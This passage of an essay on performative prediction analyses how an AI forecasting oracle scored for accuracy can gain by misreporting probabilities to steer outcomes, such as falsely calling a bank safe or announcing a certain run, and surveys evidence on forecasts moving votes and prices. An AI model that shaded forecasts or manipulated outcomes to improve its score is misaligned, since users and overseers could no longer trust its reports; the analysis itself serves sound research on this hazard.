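The 60% forecast is unstable. If the oracle announces 59%, the chance of a run becomes slightly less than 59%, and repeated corrections would take the forecast down to 10%. Starting from 61%, they would take it up to 90%. Each correction is small, however, because the curve stays close to the diagonal. Once the newspaper has printed it, any forecast between 10% and 90% is within 5.4 percentage points of the actual chance of a run. An oracle that only had to be accurate to within six points could therefore make a run either very unlikely or very likely.

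In Rubi and Johannes's stock-market example, a prediction of a rise and a prediction of a fall would each come true if made, so there are several fixed points. An oracle trained only for accuracy would favour the more predictable future. Suppose a forecast of a 5% rise would be right on average, with a typical error of 3 percentage points, and a forecast of a 10% fall would also be right on average, with a typical error of 2. The expected squared error is 9 for the rise and 4 for the fall. The oracle could honestly make either forecast, but it would get a better score by predicting the fall and thereby causing it.

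Rubi and Johannes would like an oracle that ignores the consequences of its prediction when choosing it. They think such an oracle is unlikely to arise by default and that nobody knows how to train one reliably. Heitzig would remove the choice differently, by having the oracle report a set of probabilities.

### What an oracle would announce if outcomes decided its score

Accuracy sounds like a harmless thing to reward. A proper scoring rule is supposed to guarantee that honesty earns the best expected score, and the squared penalty (the squared distance between the forecast and an outcome of 0 or 1) is a standard example. If the oracle announces p and the event then has probability q, the expected penalty is

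(q − p)² + q(1 − q).

The term (q − p)² measures the error in the forecast, and the term q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the event is. The second term is 0 when the event is sure to happen or sure not to, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when q is 50%. If the forecast can't affect q, the oracle can reduce only the error, so it does best by announcing q. If the forecast does affect q, the oracle can also gain by making the event less uncertain.

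For the bank with q(p) = 0.04 + 0.6p, the honest forecast is 10%. It has no error and an uncertainty of 0.1 × 0.9, so its expected penalty is 0.09. A forecast of 0% leaves a risk of 4%. The error then adds 0.0016 to the expected penalty and the uncertainty adds 0.0384, for a total of 0.04, the lowest of any forecast. An oracle that optimized only its score would therefore forecast no risk, although one in 25 such banks would still fail.

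That lie happens to help the depositors, because it keeps the risk of a run at 4%, while the truth would have raised it to 10%. In the newspaper example, however, the oracle minimizes its expected penalty by starting a run. If it announces that a run is certain, the probability of one becomes 94.6% and the expected penalty is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 10%.

The following table gives the best forecast under the squared penalty for several reaction functions.

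| Reaction function | Correct forecast | Best-scoring forecast | Probability that results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 + 0.6p (the bank) | 10% | 0% | 4% |
| 0.24 + 0.2p (a riskier bank, calmer depositors) | 30% | 23.3% | 28.7% |
| 0.9 − 0.8p (the water shortage) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 − 0.8p (a slightly wetter city) | 44.4% | 46.2% | 43.1% |
| The newspaper's bank run | 10%, 60% or 90% | 100% | 94.6% |

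An honest forecast scores best only in the water shortage example, and only because the numbers there happen to be symmetrical. When the forecaster moves slightly away from a correct forecast, the error part of the score grows with the square of the move, so it stays negligible. The uncertainty part changes in proportion to the move, so moving in one direction nearly always lowers the total. The exceptions are where the outcome stops responding to the forecast, or where the correct forecast is exactly 50%, because uncertainty peaks there and a small move barely changes it.

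Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem extends beyond the squared penalty to every strictly proper scoring rule. For any such rule, there are reaction functions with a single correct forecast for which some other forecast scores better. This happens even when a one-point change in the forecast moves the probability by less than a point. They also show that if a reaction function is picked at random from a broad class of smooth ones, then with probability 1 no forecast other than 0% or 100% is both correct and best-scoring.

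The size of the incentive also matters. For the bank with a slope of 0.2, shading the forecast lowers the oracle's expected penalty only from 0.21 to about 0.207, and a training process with noisy data might not pick up such a small gain. The gain is much larger when the forecast has a stronger influence on the outcome. In the bank-failure example, lying more than halves the penalty.

A well-calibrated oracle can still have a high expected penalty. Perdomo gives an example in which the probability is always one point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50%, and one point below it for higher forecasts. An oracle that randomises between 50% and a slightly higher figure is almost perfectly calibrated, but its expected penalty is about 0.25, which is practically the worst available. If it always announced 0%, it would be overconfident by one point, but its expected penalty would be only 0.01.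 The designers have to decide whether the oracle should describe an uncertain world faithfully or help to make the world more certain. If they don't, the scoring rule they use will determine which it does.

### How large the errors are, and what better scoring can do

Oesterheld and colleagues also give a limit on how wrong the best-scoring forecast can be. For a yes-or-no question under the squared penalty, its error is at most the steepest slope of the reaction function multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%. If a one-point change in the forecast never moves the probability by more than 0.2 points, the error can't exceed 10 percentage points, and the forecast lies within 12.5 points of the correct one. The riskier bank in the table reaches this limit. Its forecast of 23.3% is 26.7 points from 50%, and it is too low by a fifth of that distance, or 5.3 points.

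The logarithmic rule, which developers use to train language models, penalises a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. It does better, with a largest error of about 4.5 points at the same slope of 0.2. In simulations with straight-line reaction functions, the errors actually reached these limits for slopes up to 0.5.

For yes-or-no questions, designers who know an upper limit on the slope can make the error as small as they like by using a scoring rule whose penalty for misreporting rises exponentially with the probability. For the bank with a slope of 0.6, a rule whose penalties for small errors grow in proportion to e^(60p) would lead the oracle to announce 12.5%, and the risk would then be 11.5%. That error of one percentage point is much better than a false assurance that the bank is perfectly safe.

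That rule makes the incentive for accuracy very uneven. The same small error is penalized about 22,000 times as heavily when the true probability is two-thirds as when it is one half. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one half. An AI trained in this way might forecast badly wherever the incentive was weak. They prove that every scoring rule with such a guarantee has the same defect, which gets exponentially worse as the permitted error shrinks. I think such rules are useful only in theory, except perhaps for questions whose likely answers fall in a narrow range, where the incentive varies much less.

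With three or more outcomes, even this repair fails. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule can then push the error below a certain level, which is roughly proportional to the forecast's influence on the outcome when that influence is weak. The extra outcomes give the oracle more ways to misreport. It can shift its forecast in a direction where the inaccuracy lowers its score only slightly, while the world's reaction makes the outcome easier to predict. A presidential election with two serious candidates is close to a yes-or-no question, but the price of bitcoin has many possible values.

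To see how large the errors might be, the same researchers generated 1,000 random reaction functions for a question with five outcomes and found the best-scoring forecast for 948 of them (the others took too long to compute). The typical error was about as large as moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another, and a quarter of the forecasts had errors equivalent to moving at least 10. The forecast often has a lot of influence under randomly generated reaction functions, so these results show only that large errors don't require a contrived example.

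### Retraining until nothing changes

The incentive to misreport arises when the oracle chooses its forecast and the resulting probability together. It disappears if the training procedure treats the probability as given, adjusts the forecast to match, and repeats the process with new data. For the first bank, if the oracle announces 4%, 6.4% of such banks fail, so it announces 6.4% next time. The next two rounds give 7.8% and 8.7%, with each round closing 40% of the remaining gap to 10%. The oracle converges to the correct forecast without searching for the announcement that scores best.

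Machine-learning researchers call this subject performative prediction. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt founded it in 2020 with a framework for models that make many predictions and thereby change the data. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower error on the data that results from its use. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data that its own use would produce. For the bank, 10% is stable and 0% is optimal. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a model can reduce its error by learning about the world as it is or by changing the world to make it easier to predict.

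Training methods differ in whether they favour stable or optimal forecasts, even when they grade the oracle on the same outcomes with the same rule. Repeatedly fitting a model to the latest outcomes leads towards a stable forecast. Trying out many announcements and keeping whichever scored best leads towards an optimal one, with its incentives to steer the outcome.

Retraining works only if the reaction is weak enough. The founding paper proved that it converges to a single stable model when a measure of the forecast's influence is below 1. For one probability under the squared penalty, that measure is the absolute value of the slope. The underdog election has a slope of −1.5. If a pollster could rerun it, using each result as the next forecast, the forecasts would go from 54% to 48%, then 57%, then 43.5%, moving further from the stable forecast of 51.6% each time.

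Anyone who knew the reaction function could find 51.6% with simple algebra. With many connected forecasts, finding a stable point can be very hard even for someone who knows the function. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once the influence is even slightly above 1, the problem is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Nobody knows a fast general method for doing that. The result holds even when the penalty is quadratic and the data shift linearly with the forecasts. A proof that correct forecasts exist therefore doesn't mean that an oracle can find them, although the result concerns the worst case and an actual economy might be easier.

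Randomising helps here as well. Farina and Perdomo show that a stable random mixture of models always exists when the penalty is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the model's parameters, even if thresholds make people's reactions jump. Their method finds such a mixture in few deployments, or rounds in which the developer releases a model and watches how people respond. Halving the permitted error adds a roughly fixed number of deployments, whereas with the earlier method it multiplied the number. This helps a platform that can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. But the number of deployments also grows with the number of parameters, and a large language model has billions. The penalty for a neural network also generally isn't convex.

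### What the oracle has to know

Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the forecaster knows the reaction function. An oracle would therefore have to know who will read its forecast, how much they will trust it and what they will do in response. A correct public forecast usually exists, but past statistics may not contain the information the forecaster needs to find it, so a weaker form of Morgenstern's objection still holds.

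An oracle that is moderately wrong about how people will react to its forecast can still be nearly right about what happens, but its forecast may be far from the one a better-informed oracle would have given. Suppose the oracle believes that the slope for the first bank is 0.6 and announces 10%, but depositors are more nervous and the slope is really 0.8. The risk becomes 12%, so the forecast is only two points too low. An oracle that knew the true slope would have announced 20%, and that announcement would have raised the risk from 12% to 20%.

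The reaction function can also change with the oracle's record. If the oracle told depositors that every bank was perfectly safe and one in 25 then failed, its assurances would presumably stop calming them, because they would no longer believe it. The basic framework of performative prediction leaves this out, because it assumes that the same model always produces the same data. Methods that learn the reaction by trial and error need many similar cases, and the reaction must stay stable long enough to be learned. Bank failures and loan defaults may supply enough cases. The 2028 presidential election will happen only once, so an oracle would have to use earlier elections, in which people were reading other forecasters, to estimate how voters would respond to different forecasts.

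## Experiments and market studies on how far forecasts move votes and prices

It is hard to measure how voters and investors respond to forecasts, because whatever leads a forecaster to change a forecast, such as a new poll, may also change people's minds directly. The better studies avoid this problem by using forecasts that changed at random, by accident, or for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Few of them involve an AI, so they give only a rough idea of how much an oracle might influence votes and prices.

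### Forecasts that keep voters at home

Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, studied forecasts that give a candidate's chance of winning instead of her share of the vote. An 87% chance of winning and a 55% share can describe the same race. In a survey experiment, 4,151 Americans read about an imaginary Senate candidate who shared their views. Those who saw the 55% share expected her to get 56.5% of the vote on average, while those who saw the 87% chance expected 64.6%, which would be a landslide.

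The second experiment was a voting game with 1,171 people, who each played five rounds. They started with $15 and joined one of two teams at random. Voting cost $1. A player gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw their team's projected vote share and its chance of winning. Both numbers supposedly came from a poll of the players but were random. When the stated chance was 20 percentage points away from even, voting fell by 3.4 points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1). At 40 points away, it fell by 6.9 points. The projected vote share had no detectable effect, though it varied only between 40% and 60%.

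Because the numbers were random, this is good evidence that the forecasts themselves changed the players' behaviour. It is weaker evidence about elections, because spending a dollar in a game is not much like queueing to vote and, unlike many voters, the players had no lifelong attachment to a side. Real electorates are also far larger, although the effect didn't shrink when Westwood and colleagues told players that their group had several hundred members. The researchers say field experiments would make the findings more convincing.

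Lower turnout doesn't necessarily change who wins. The players voted less both when their team looked likely to win and when it looked likely to lose. If both sides see a forecast and react similarly, the result stays roughly the same. Westwood and colleagues suspect the reaction was lopsided in the 2016 US presidential election. The forecasting sites had mostly left-leaning audiences and gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning. She lost Michigan by 0.2 percentage points and Pennsylvania by 0.7. Their game makes this explanation plausible, but it can't show that she lost either state because of the forecasts.

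The game also allows a rough estimate of a reaction function's slope. Suppose an electorate is evenly divided and 60% of each side normally votes. A forecast raises one candidate's stated chance of winning from 50% to 70%, and all her supporters see it but none of her opponent's do. If her supporters' turnout falls by 3.4 points, she gets 48.5% of the vote. Assuming the same polling uncertainty as in the survey experiment, her actual chance of winning falls by about 13 points, so the slope is roughly −0.65. If only a tenth of her supporters see the forecast, the slope is about −0.06.

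More accurate polls would make the reaction steeper, because a small shift in votes would change the candidate's chances more. Halving the uncertainty in the first case gives a slope of about −1.2. The direction of the effect also depends on who is ahead. A forecast of 70% is self-defeating here because it makes her supporters complacent, which lowers their turnout. A forecast of 30% would also lower their turnout, by discouraging them, and so would help to make itself true.

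On the night of the 2018 congressional elections, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives because its live forecast handled partial vote counts wrongly. The Republicans' odds on the betting market PredictIt rose above 50%, and US government bond yields briefly jumped by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Financial experts thought traders were expecting more inflation under a Republican House, and little else was happening that could have moved yields. This is some evidence that the forecast moved prices, but it comes from a single evening, and some traders may have misread the same vote counts themselves.

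### Voters who already knew the result

French citizens in the Caribbean and French Polynesia used to vote in presidential elections after the result was practically settled. Television channels announced estimates as soon as mainland polls closed at 8 p.m., when polling stations in these western territories were still open because of the time difference. The estimates were usually within 0.3 percentage points of the final figures. A reform that took effect in 2005 moved the territories' vote to the Saturday, before anyone knew the mainland result.

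Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, compared these territories with French territories to the east, which had always voted before the announcement. From 2002 to 2007, average turnout rose from 46% to 65% in the west and from 55% to 64% in the east. They estimated that knowing the result had reduced turnout by about 11 percentage points. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 6 to 18 points.

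The comparison included only nine overseas territories, so an unrelated change in a few of them could distort it. But Morton and colleagues found no significant change in turnout at parliamentary elections, where the local seat was still undecided when people in the western territories voted. This makes it less likely that people there had simply become keener on voting.

The announcement had a large effect on turnout but almost no effect on who became president. The western territories had about 1.5% of the electorate, and in nearly every round the mainland margin was too large for them to overturn. An oracle's forecast of the winner could likewise affect many voters without changing who wins, and the oracle would then not need to correct the forecast for its own influence.

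In the 2017 French presidential election, Belgian and Swiss media published exit polls before voting ended. According to *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections*, this reduced turnout by 3 to 4 points. An ordinary forecast would probably have a smaller effect, because it leaves some doubt about the result. An oracle with an excellent record might have a larger effect if it predicted an almost certain win, but it would mostly do so in lopsided races, where turnout matters least.

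### Whether voters follow the leader

Forecasts could also influence which candidate people choose. Morton and colleagues report a bandwagon effect in the western territories. Before the reform, a candidate with a bigger lead on the mainland also tended to have a bigger lead in those territories. After the reform, this relationship reversed.

This finding is much less secure than the one about turnout. Only four rounds in the data took place after the reform, two in 2007 and two in 2012. The conservative Nicolas Sarkozy led both rounds in 2007 by five or six points, and the socialist François Hollande led both in 2012 by one to three. If the western territories preferred the left, Sarkozy would have done worse there than Hollande despite his bigger national leads, whatever voters knew about the exit polls.

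Researchers disagree about whether bandwagon effects exist. Dahlgaard's *How Election Polls Shape Voting Behaviour* lists recent studies that found them in the Netherlands, France, Austria and Germany. For *The Power of Polls?*, Roy, Singh and Fournier (2021) ran ten experiments in six countries, randomly choosing which participants in a simulated election campaign could see polls. Those who saw them were no more likely to support the leading party, according to The Conversation's *Could Labour's massive poll lead affect as well as reflect how it performs at the election?* (2024). The article concludes that there is very little evidence for a bandwagon effect, though parties may benefit from appearing to gain ground. A simulated campaign can't reproduce months of news coverage or pressure from friends, so these experiments might miss an effect that builds slowly.

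Even the effect on turnout doesn't always appear in real elections. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) showed people polls suggesting that an election was close or not close. The polls changed people's beliefs about the race but not whether they voted, and a much larger experiment during the 2014 elections for state governors gave a similar result. They warn that the strength of this evidence depends on how much the polls changed people's beliefs. *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout* (Biggers, Hendry and Huber, 2024) reached the opposite conclusion.

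How people receive the message may explain some of the disagreement. According to Westwood and colleagues, earlier experiments found that news of a close race raised turnout among people who heard it by telephone but had no effect when sent by postcard. Many people may have thrown the postcards away unread. Someone who asks an oracle about an election has chosen to read the answer, so the telephone experiments are probably the better guide.

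### Predictions that fade after publication

In financial markets, publishing a forecast can change what it describes. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, examined 97 company characteristics that researchers had used to predict share returns. For each one, they compared the returns from trading on it in three periods: the years the original study covered, the years from then until its publication, and the years after publication.

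Returns were 26% lower in the second period than in the first, and 58% lower in the third. For example, a strategy that earned 1% a month in the original data would have earned 0.74% before publication and 0.42% afterwards. Some of the first drop probably came from flukes in the original data, which would have disappeared even if no investor had known about them. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further drop of 32 percentage points to investors who had learned of the research. That drop is about 43% of the return that remained before publication.

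Publication dates were not random, and cheaper trading over the decades may also have reduced the returns. But returns fell more for predictors with higher original returns, which would have attracted the most investors. Returns also remained larger among shares that were costly or risky to trade. Both patterns are consistent with investors acting on the research.

This finding is compatible with Rubi and Johannes's example, in which a trusted oracle's stock-market forecasts come true, because the finding concerns returns and the example concerns prices. Suppose a share costs $100, and an oracle predicts that it will cost $110 in a month. If traders believe the forecast, they may buy until the share costs $109 today. The price can still reach $110, but anyone who buys at $109 earns less than 1%, not the 10% that the forecast implied when the share cost $100.

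### Trading while ChatGPT was down

Research on publishing forecasts concerns the effect of the answer. Outages of a popular AI service give some evidence about the effect of the AI's presence, because they remove all of its answers at once. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) identified eight major ChatGPT outages during US trading hours between February and August 2023. They lasted from 18 minutes to four hours, averaging about two hours.

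Trading in shares fell during the outages. Singapore Management University, the researchers' university, has published two figures for the drop: roughly 10% of average trading volume in Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, and roughly 6% in a later article. Trading took about half an hour to drop, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. The drop was larger for companies that had just released news and for those with many short-term institutional investors.

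A drop in volume doesn't have to change prices, since every trade has a buyer and a seller. But Cheng, Lin and Zhao also found that each trade moved prices less during the outages, and that returns varied less. They interpret this as a sign that fewer well-informed investors were trading. They found that, over longer periods, AI-assisted trading made share prices more informative. The study doesn't show what investors asked ChatGPT or whether they followed its advice.

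Two other studies looked at retail investors, who trade with their own money. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) examined 2,340 stocks and found that retail trading volume fell by 5.6% during ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research on what people bought and sold. Soon after ChatGPT's release, retail trades began to match an AI's judgement of whether the news about a company was good or bad, and the match weakened during outages. This comes closer than the drop in volume to showing that ChatGPT's answers were influencing people's trades, although it doesn't identify the effect of any particular answer.

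An outage of a few hours shows only part of the effect of an AI's presence. A fund that has replaced its analysts with an AI doesn't rehire them during the outage, and an investor who learned something from ChatGPT yesterday still knows it today. But some people probably just postpone their trades until the service returns, so a short outage may exaggerate how much trading would fall without it in the long run.

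These outages also happened when fewer investors used AI. Nearly half of the 2,175 retail investors surveyed for *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024) already used it, mainly to gather and interpret financial information. Li and Wu counted over 1.7 million questions about shares that people asked one large Chinese AI service in the first half of 2024. Investors can now switch more easily to another chatbot, so researchers may learn less from a single service's outage than they did in 2023. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) describes a March 2026 paper that therefore looks at outages of Claude and Gemini as well as ChatGPT.

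### When many traders get the same answer

As more people use an AI's forecasts, those forecasts may become less profitable. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) asked language models whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's share price. The headlines were published after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model couldn't remember what had happened. GPT-4's scores matched the direction of the market's first reaction on about 90% of days. That reaction came too quickly for anyone to profit from predicting it, but the scores also predicted slower price movements afterwards, especially for small companies and bad news.

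The returns from trading on these scores fell as more people adopted language models, much as the returns on published predictors had fallen. Lopez-Lira and Tang think the market was absorbing the information faster. Many other things changed while adoption rose, so this evidence is weaker than their evidence from outages. The market also hasn't absorbed all the information the models can provide. In *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule*, Lehner and Lopez-Lira (2026) found that signals from language models still predicted returns after accounting for standard explanations.

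Widespread use can also make a worthless signal look good. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, warned in a 2026 report that many AI systems may find the same meaningless pattern in past data. If they all trade on it, their trades move prices, and the pattern seems to work for a while. An investor who checked the forecasts against the market would see them succeed and might invest more.

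*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* models both the benefits and the dangers of AI use in markets. At first, wider use brings more information into prices. Beyond some point, the harm from traders making the same mistakes outweighs the benefit, and the market becomes less efficient. The study also finds that prices absorbed news more slowly during ChatGPT outages. This suggests that AI was still helping during the period studied, but it doesn't show how much further use could grow before the effect reversed.

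It matters whether traders' AI systems agree. Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) measured disagreement among six language models about companies and found that trading volume was higher when the models disagreed. One natural explanation is that some traders get a favourable answer and buy from others who get an unfavourable one, so much of the effect on the price cancels out. If all of them consulted the same oracle and got the same answer, they would push the price in the same direction. (Different language models often make the same mistakes, so having several of them offers only partial protection.)

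The effect also depends on who uses the AI. Lin Peng and colleagues compared AI-written posts on two investment sites from 2022 to 2024. On Seeking Alpha, which has editors, the posts helped prices reflect information. On WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum known for risky bets, they increased discussion and encouraged speculation. Even a good estimate of how Seeking Alpha's readers respond to AI would therefore be a poor guide to how WallStreetBets users would respond.

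### A trusted oracle that proves itself wrong

The legal scholar Saul Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, considers how a famous investor's forecasts might defeat themselves. His example is Warren Buffett, whose decisions other investors copy. Most fund managers are too obscure to have this problem.

When Buffett buys existing shares, his judgement tends to be self-fulfilling at first. If his purchase raises the share price from $30 to $33, other investors may still reasonably buy, because he chose this company over many others and probably expects a gain of more than 10%. Their purchases raise the price further. If the company's profits later disappoint, the price will fall.

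Levmore thinks self-defeating forecasts are more likely when investors are deciding whether to provide new money. Suppose Buffett warns of poor returns from private equity firms, which buy and improve companies that aren't traded on the stock market. Investors withdraw money, so the firms have to drop their least promising projects. As an invented example, suppose a firm could finance ten equally large projects with returns of 12%, 11%, 10% and so on down to 3%, for an average of 7.5%. If it loses half its money and keeps the best five, its average return rises to 10%, and Buffett's warning looks mistaken.

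The same warning also lowers the value of the private equity firms themselves, because investors want to sell their stakes. As a forecast of the firms' value it is therefore self-fulfilling, even though it is self-defeating as a forecast of their projects' earnings. An oracle asked how private equity will "do" over the next five years would need to know whether the user meant the firms' value or the projects' earnings.

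The argument holds only if enough people follow Buffett, private equity firms know which of their projects are best, and investors are a little short-sighted. If investors foresaw that the withdrawals would raise returns, many would stay. Levmore expects them to learn this if the same thing happens repeatedly, and the effect should then disappear. He offers no measurements and admits that Buffett's influence would be hard to separate from everything else that affects private equity. I would treat the essay as an account of how a market oracle could make its own forecast wrong, not as evidence that this happens often.

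If people's reactions to a forecast can change the outcome, whether it comes true doesn't show how good the forecaster was. Levmore recommends testing forecasters on predictions that nobody hears, or on natural events that the forecast can't affect. The test needs many predictions, and the forecaster must not be able to give different audiences different predictions and later cite whichever one came true. An oracle that answers millions of people separately would have many opportunities to do this.

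Keeping forecasts secret prevents the answers from affecting outcomes, but the oracle's presence can still affect them if people use it for other things. Secret forecasts also don't test how well the oracle predicts people's reactions to a forecast, a skill that readers of public forecasts rely on. An oracle could therefore do very well on secret forecasts and badly on public ones. If its developers published a random half of its forecasts and kept the rest secret, they could test both skills and estimate the effect of publication from the difference in outcomes.

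Testing a forecaster's skill with secret forecasts would work for thousands of share prices but not for presidential elections. *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) discusses a paper in which Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood argue that these elections are too rare to show whether a forecaster has any skill.

### Performative power

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner developed a general measure of a predictor's influence with Meena Jagadeesan in 2022. They called it performative power. They had in mind digital platforms such as search engines, but the definition also suits an oracle:

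1. Choose a group of people and something to measure about each of them, such as which links they click or how much bitcoin they buy.
2. List the changes that the platform could make to its predictions or rankings.
3. For each change, work out how far it would move each person's behaviour from what it would otherwise be, and take the average.
4. The largest of these averages is the platform's performative power.

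Performative power is the maximum, over all permitted changes f, of the average expected distance between z and z(f), where z is a person's current behaviour and z(f) is their behaviour after change f. Measuring it doesn't require knowing why people react as they do. A platform with low performative power has little to gain from steering people, so it might as well predict what they would do anyway.

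An oracle's performative power depends on which forecasts it can announce. Suppose the measured quantity is the risk of failure of the bank with q(p) = 0.04 + 0.6p. The correct forecast leaves that risk at 10%. An oracle that may announce any probability could raise it to 64%, so its performative power is 54 percentage points. If its operators block every forecast above 20%, the oracle can only raise the risk to 16% or lower it to 4%, so its power is 6 points. Restricting an oracle's answers can limit its influence, but this restriction would also block an honest warning about a bank that was in danger.

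Mendler-Dünner, Gabriele Carovano and Hardt later measured the performative power of online search in *An Engine, Not a Camera*. Participants installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results and recorded which ones they clicked. Because the order was random, the researchers could separate the effect of a result's position from that of its quality. Over tens of thousands of clicks, moving a result down the page substantially reduced how many people clicked it.

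A similar experiment could measure how an oracle affects its users. Its developers might withhold bitcoin forecasts from a random group of users for a week and compare how much bitcoin each group bought. This wouldn't reveal the full effect on the price, because both groups trade in the same market. If the forecasts led one group to buy and raised the price, the other group might notice and buy too, and the comparison would understate the forecasts' influence. People may also follow a search engine more readily than an oracle, because clicking a link doesn't put their savings at risk.

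### Few users and a billion users

The studies measure different parts of a forecaster's influence, and few measure a change in the event being forecast.

| Evidence | What differed | What it bears on | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westwood and colleagues, voting game | The chance of winning that players saw | Effect of the answer | Willingness to vote |
| Morton and colleagues | Whether voters could know the result | Effect of an almost certain answer | Turnout, but hardly ever the winner |
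| McLean and Pontiff | Whether the research was public | Effect of the answer | The predicted returns themselves |
| Cheng, Lin and Zhao | Whether ChatGPT was working | Effect of presence, over a few hours | Trading volume and short-run price movements |
| The online search experiment | The order of results | Effect of the answer | Clicks |

Both effects should be negligible for a private oracle that a few ordinary people consult occasionally, so asking it about the election is almost the same as asking it about the eclipse.

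An oracle with few users can still affect an election if those users are powerful. Westwood and colleagues mention that James Comey, the FBI director in 2016, was certain that Clinton would win. He later said this was why he felt obliged to tell Congress, shortly before the election, that he was reopening an investigation into her emails. Press reports also suggest that the Obama administration's confidence in her victory contributed to its muted response to Russian interference. If a private oracle had given either of them that confidence, its answer could have affected the election without any voter reading it. In markets, the amount of money traded on a forecast matters more than the number of people who read it. *Generative AI and Asset Management* found that hedge funds using generative AI earned 2% to 4% more a year than those that didn't, and that their use of it made prices more efficient.

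An oracle with a billion users is in effect publishing its forecasts, even if it answers each user privately. In a survey of 2,499 people in Britain, the UK AI Security Institute found that about 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot in the week before the 2024 general election for information relevant to their choice. If 13% of one candidate's supporters saw the same forecast and reacted like the players in the voting game, the slope in the earlier example would be about −0.08. The real figure would probably be closer to zero, because the other candidate's supporters would be asking too. An oracle could usually ignore an effect of that size when forecasting a presidential election, unless the race was very close or many more people were following its forecasts.

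Bitcoin is more of a problem because traders have a direct reason to act on a forecast, and research on published predictors shows that they do so enough to change returns. The oracle's presence may have an even larger effect, because a billion users would use it in many decisions unrelated to bitcoin forecasts. The outage studies cover only what happens when an AI service is down for a few hours, and nobody can switch off a widely used oracle for a year to see what the price would have been without it.

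## AI progress and AI policy: cases where the system asked was itself a cause

Several events in the autumn of 2026 depended heavily on what a few AI systems and their developers were doing. Before each one, somebody could have asked a leading model an ordinary question whose true answer depended partly on that model, a closely related model or the company behind it. The connection is unusually easy to trace in these cases, so they can't show how common such dependence is. Most of the questions people asked chatbots that autumn presumably didn't have it.

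### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Suppose somebody had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in early October 2026, "Will the Riemann hypothesis be proved before 2027?" The question does not mention AI, but on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that all the steps were valid.

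Few forecasters had expected a proof so soon. A year earlier, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, was December 2059. The date was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and had moved to about 2035 just before the announcement, as the blogger thezvi reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. (Some of these predictions were stale, because many users don't keep theirs up to date.) The mathematician Terence Tao suggested "maybe 2050" 35 days before the proof came out. The hypothesis is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, only one of which had an accepted solution. According to Understanding AI, a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another by the end of the year. (This wasn't necessarily a mistake, since a good forecaster will sometimes give 10% to something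 that then happens.)

Some evidence of AI's progress on the problem was public. In August, Anthropic described how an unreleased version of Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had raised a known lower bound in a closely related problem from 41.6% to 67.2%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reported that the company didn't expect those techniques to lead to a proof. Alpöge's timeline of the proof begins with a result that OpenAI announced on October 6 and ends on November 16.

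The version of Claude available to the public in October was probably not the one that helped find the proof. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* noted that Alpöge's announcement didn't say which version he used, but the Israeli newspaper Globes, in an article on who should receive the prize money, described it as an advanced, unreleased version. The public version couldn't have learned about that work from its training data. At best, it could have inferred from the August announcement that Anthropic was probably still trying, with better models than itself.

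The answer also depended on when Anthropic allowed the proof to appear. Alpöge wrote that he had messaged "Dario", apparently Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, about whether he could announce it, and that "there was a constraint to respect". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he called the timing "horrible" without explaining why. He published the day after Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, though he rejected any cynical reading of the date. If he had waited six more weeks, the proof would not have appeared before 2027, and a forecast of "no" would have looked right.

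Some invented numbers show how much a forecaster could lose by ignoring all this. Suppose that in October there was a 3% chance that somebody outside Anthropic would publish a proof before 2027. Suppose also that there was a 30% chance that Anthropic's unreleased models would find one in time, and an 80% chance that Anthropic would then publish it before January. If these chances are independent, the probability of a published proof is

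1 − 0.97 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.26.

A forecaster who left Anthropic out would say 3% instead of 26%. That omission would increase the squared penalty by about 0.054 on average, over five times the increase from ignoring an oracle that raises a candidate's chance of winning from 60% to 70%.

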